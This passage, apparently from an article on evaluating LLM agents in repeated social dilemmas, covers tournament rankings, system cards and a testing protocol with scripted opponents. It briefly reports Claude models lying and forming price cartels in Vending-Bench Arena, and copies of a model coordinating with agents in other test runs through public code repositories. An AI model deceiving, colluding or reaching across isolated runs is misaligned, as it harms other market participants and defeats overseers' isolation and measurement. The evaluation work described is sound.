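Ananda Kumar also ran a tournament among 50 versions of the trained programs, with 500 games per pair. The program with the highest win rate, 58.5%, ranked only eighth by number of rivals beaten, with 38 of 49. The program that beat the most rivals, 47, won 57.0% of its games.

A smaller tournament among the best 20 programs shows how this happens. The program that had won the most games in the larger field beat eight rivals by wide margins, winning 64.6% of those games on average, and lost narrowly to the other eleven, winning 46.1%. It ranked second by games won but ninth by number of rivals beaten.

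No ranking can fully describe such a field. Among the top 20 programs in the larger tournament, 15% of the possible groups of three formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Some of these cycles are probably noise, since three players whose results depended on coin flips would form one a quarter of the time. But the lower-rated program clearly won in 26 of the 190 pairs, and luck would produce fewer than five such results if the ratings were right.

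The choice of opponents mattered even more. One training method produced the programs that did best against a random player, a simple rule-based bot and the two LLMs, but its three entries finished 16th, 17th and 20th out of 20 against the other trained programs. They had practised more than the others against fixed opponents, which may have prepared them for unfamiliar play. The side that moved first won 63.4% of the games, so a comparison that does not alternate who moves first would be badly biased.

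For an agent that will bargain or trade, the average payoff is usually the right score, provided the test opponents resemble those it will meet. Counting how many opponents it beat makes little sense in a social dilemma, where tit-for-tat can do well without outscoring its opponent in any match. Publishing the result of every pairing lets readers weight the opponents as they choose. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs play in every possible match-up and reported average payoffs, payoffs after simulated evolution and a separate game-theoretic rating.

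### Unfamiliar partners and system cards

Good results with one regular partner may not carry over to a changing group. Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play sustained much less cooperation when partners changed, even though players could see a new partner's past behavior. Binding contracts and a third party that could act on the players' behalf worked better.

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested LLM agents with unfamiliar partners in social dilemmas played out in natural language. This is closer to how deployed agents meet than a game where each player chooses between two letters, and an agent can't succeed just by recognising a copy of itself. But nobody can calculate the best reply to a partner that may be persuaded, confused or offended, so such a contest can compare agents with one another but can't show how far the winner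 falls short of the best possible play. Scripted games can measure that gap, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

Developers publish little of either kind. They describe a model's abilities and safety tests in a document called a system card. In late August 2026, Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that system cards contained only two kinds of test with several agents: some basic measures of ability in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, the competition between simulated vending businesses. Vending-Bench Arena can reveal cartels and deception, but a model's score depends on which other models share the market. Neither kind of test measures how much a trained opponent could take from the model.

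Vending-Bench Arena has still detected effects of training. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed Claude's lies and price cartels in the benchmark to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels. Disagreements like this would be easier to resolve if system cards gave the number of games, the rivals and the rate of each behavior.

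### A protocol for a two-player dilemma

A useful evaluation needs opponents that call for different strategies. The scripted opponents below cover the main cases, and the model should play against each of them, itself, and several other models.

| Opponent | What the model's play would show |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Whether it exploits a partner that never retaliates |
| Always defect | How quickly it stops giving points away |
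| Tit-for-tat | Whether it can maintain cooperation |
| Tit-for-tat that opens with a defection | Whether it can restore cooperation after a bad start |
| Extortioner | Whether it accepts an unequal deal that pays more than refusing |
| Bayesian player | Whether it can cope with an opponent that is working out its strategy |

**What to record.** The basic measures are the model's payoff, as a share of the best possible payoff against that opponent, and the opponent's payoff. The evaluator can also record the model's forecasts of the opponent's moves. Asking for a forecast can change the model's next move, so the evaluator can copy the conversation before each move and, only in the copy, ask for the probability that the opponent will cooperate. If the opponent follows a script, a program can compare this forecast with the true probability. The evaluator should count unreadable answers separately.

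**How many games.** The sample size is the number of games, not rounds, because rounds within a game depend on one another. In the worst case, a model either cooperates throughout a game or defects throughout, with equal probability. An evaluator would then need about 100 games per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in the cooperation rate, and about 400 for a difference of 10. Thirty games are enough to detect an effect as large as the one in GPT-5.2, but not most differences between models.

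Agents with internet access also need to be isolated from other runs, because games that influence one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent games. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs.

Playing 100 games with one prompt shows how much the model's answers vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the prompt's wording. It is better to write 20 versions of the prompt and play five games with each version against every opponent. The versions should vary the persona's format, the labels, the order of the options and the layout of the record. If results differ greatly between versions, precision depends mainly on the number of versions, so the evaluator should report the range across versions as well as the average. With six scripted opponents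 and ten-round games, this takes 6,000 decisions, less than 1% of the number in Affonso's study.

The evaluator then repeats the games with all payoffs multiplied by ten, and again with the reward for betrayal raised to 7. Each repetition should include a new run of the original prompt, in case the baseline results have changed.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate and tit-for-tat, same prompt | The model adjusts to its opponent |
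| Prose and list, same opponent | The result depends on presentation |
| Original payoffs and payoffs times ten | The model reacts to the size of the numbers, although the best reply is the same |
| Betrayal worth 5 and worth 7, against tit-for-tat | The model responds to incentives, if it starts to alternate |
| Accurate forecasts but low payoffs | The model predicts its opponent but does not act on the prediction |
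| A copy and an unfamiliar model | Results from self-play do not carry over |

**Exploitability.** The last and most expensive step is to train an opponent against a frozen copy of the model that has the deployed agent's prompt and tools. The evaluator should train at least three such opponents from different random starts and test each in new games with prompt versions it did not see in training. An attacker could gain at least as much as the most successful of these opponents does. If all of them fail, the evaluator should try a different training method before calling the model hard to exploit.
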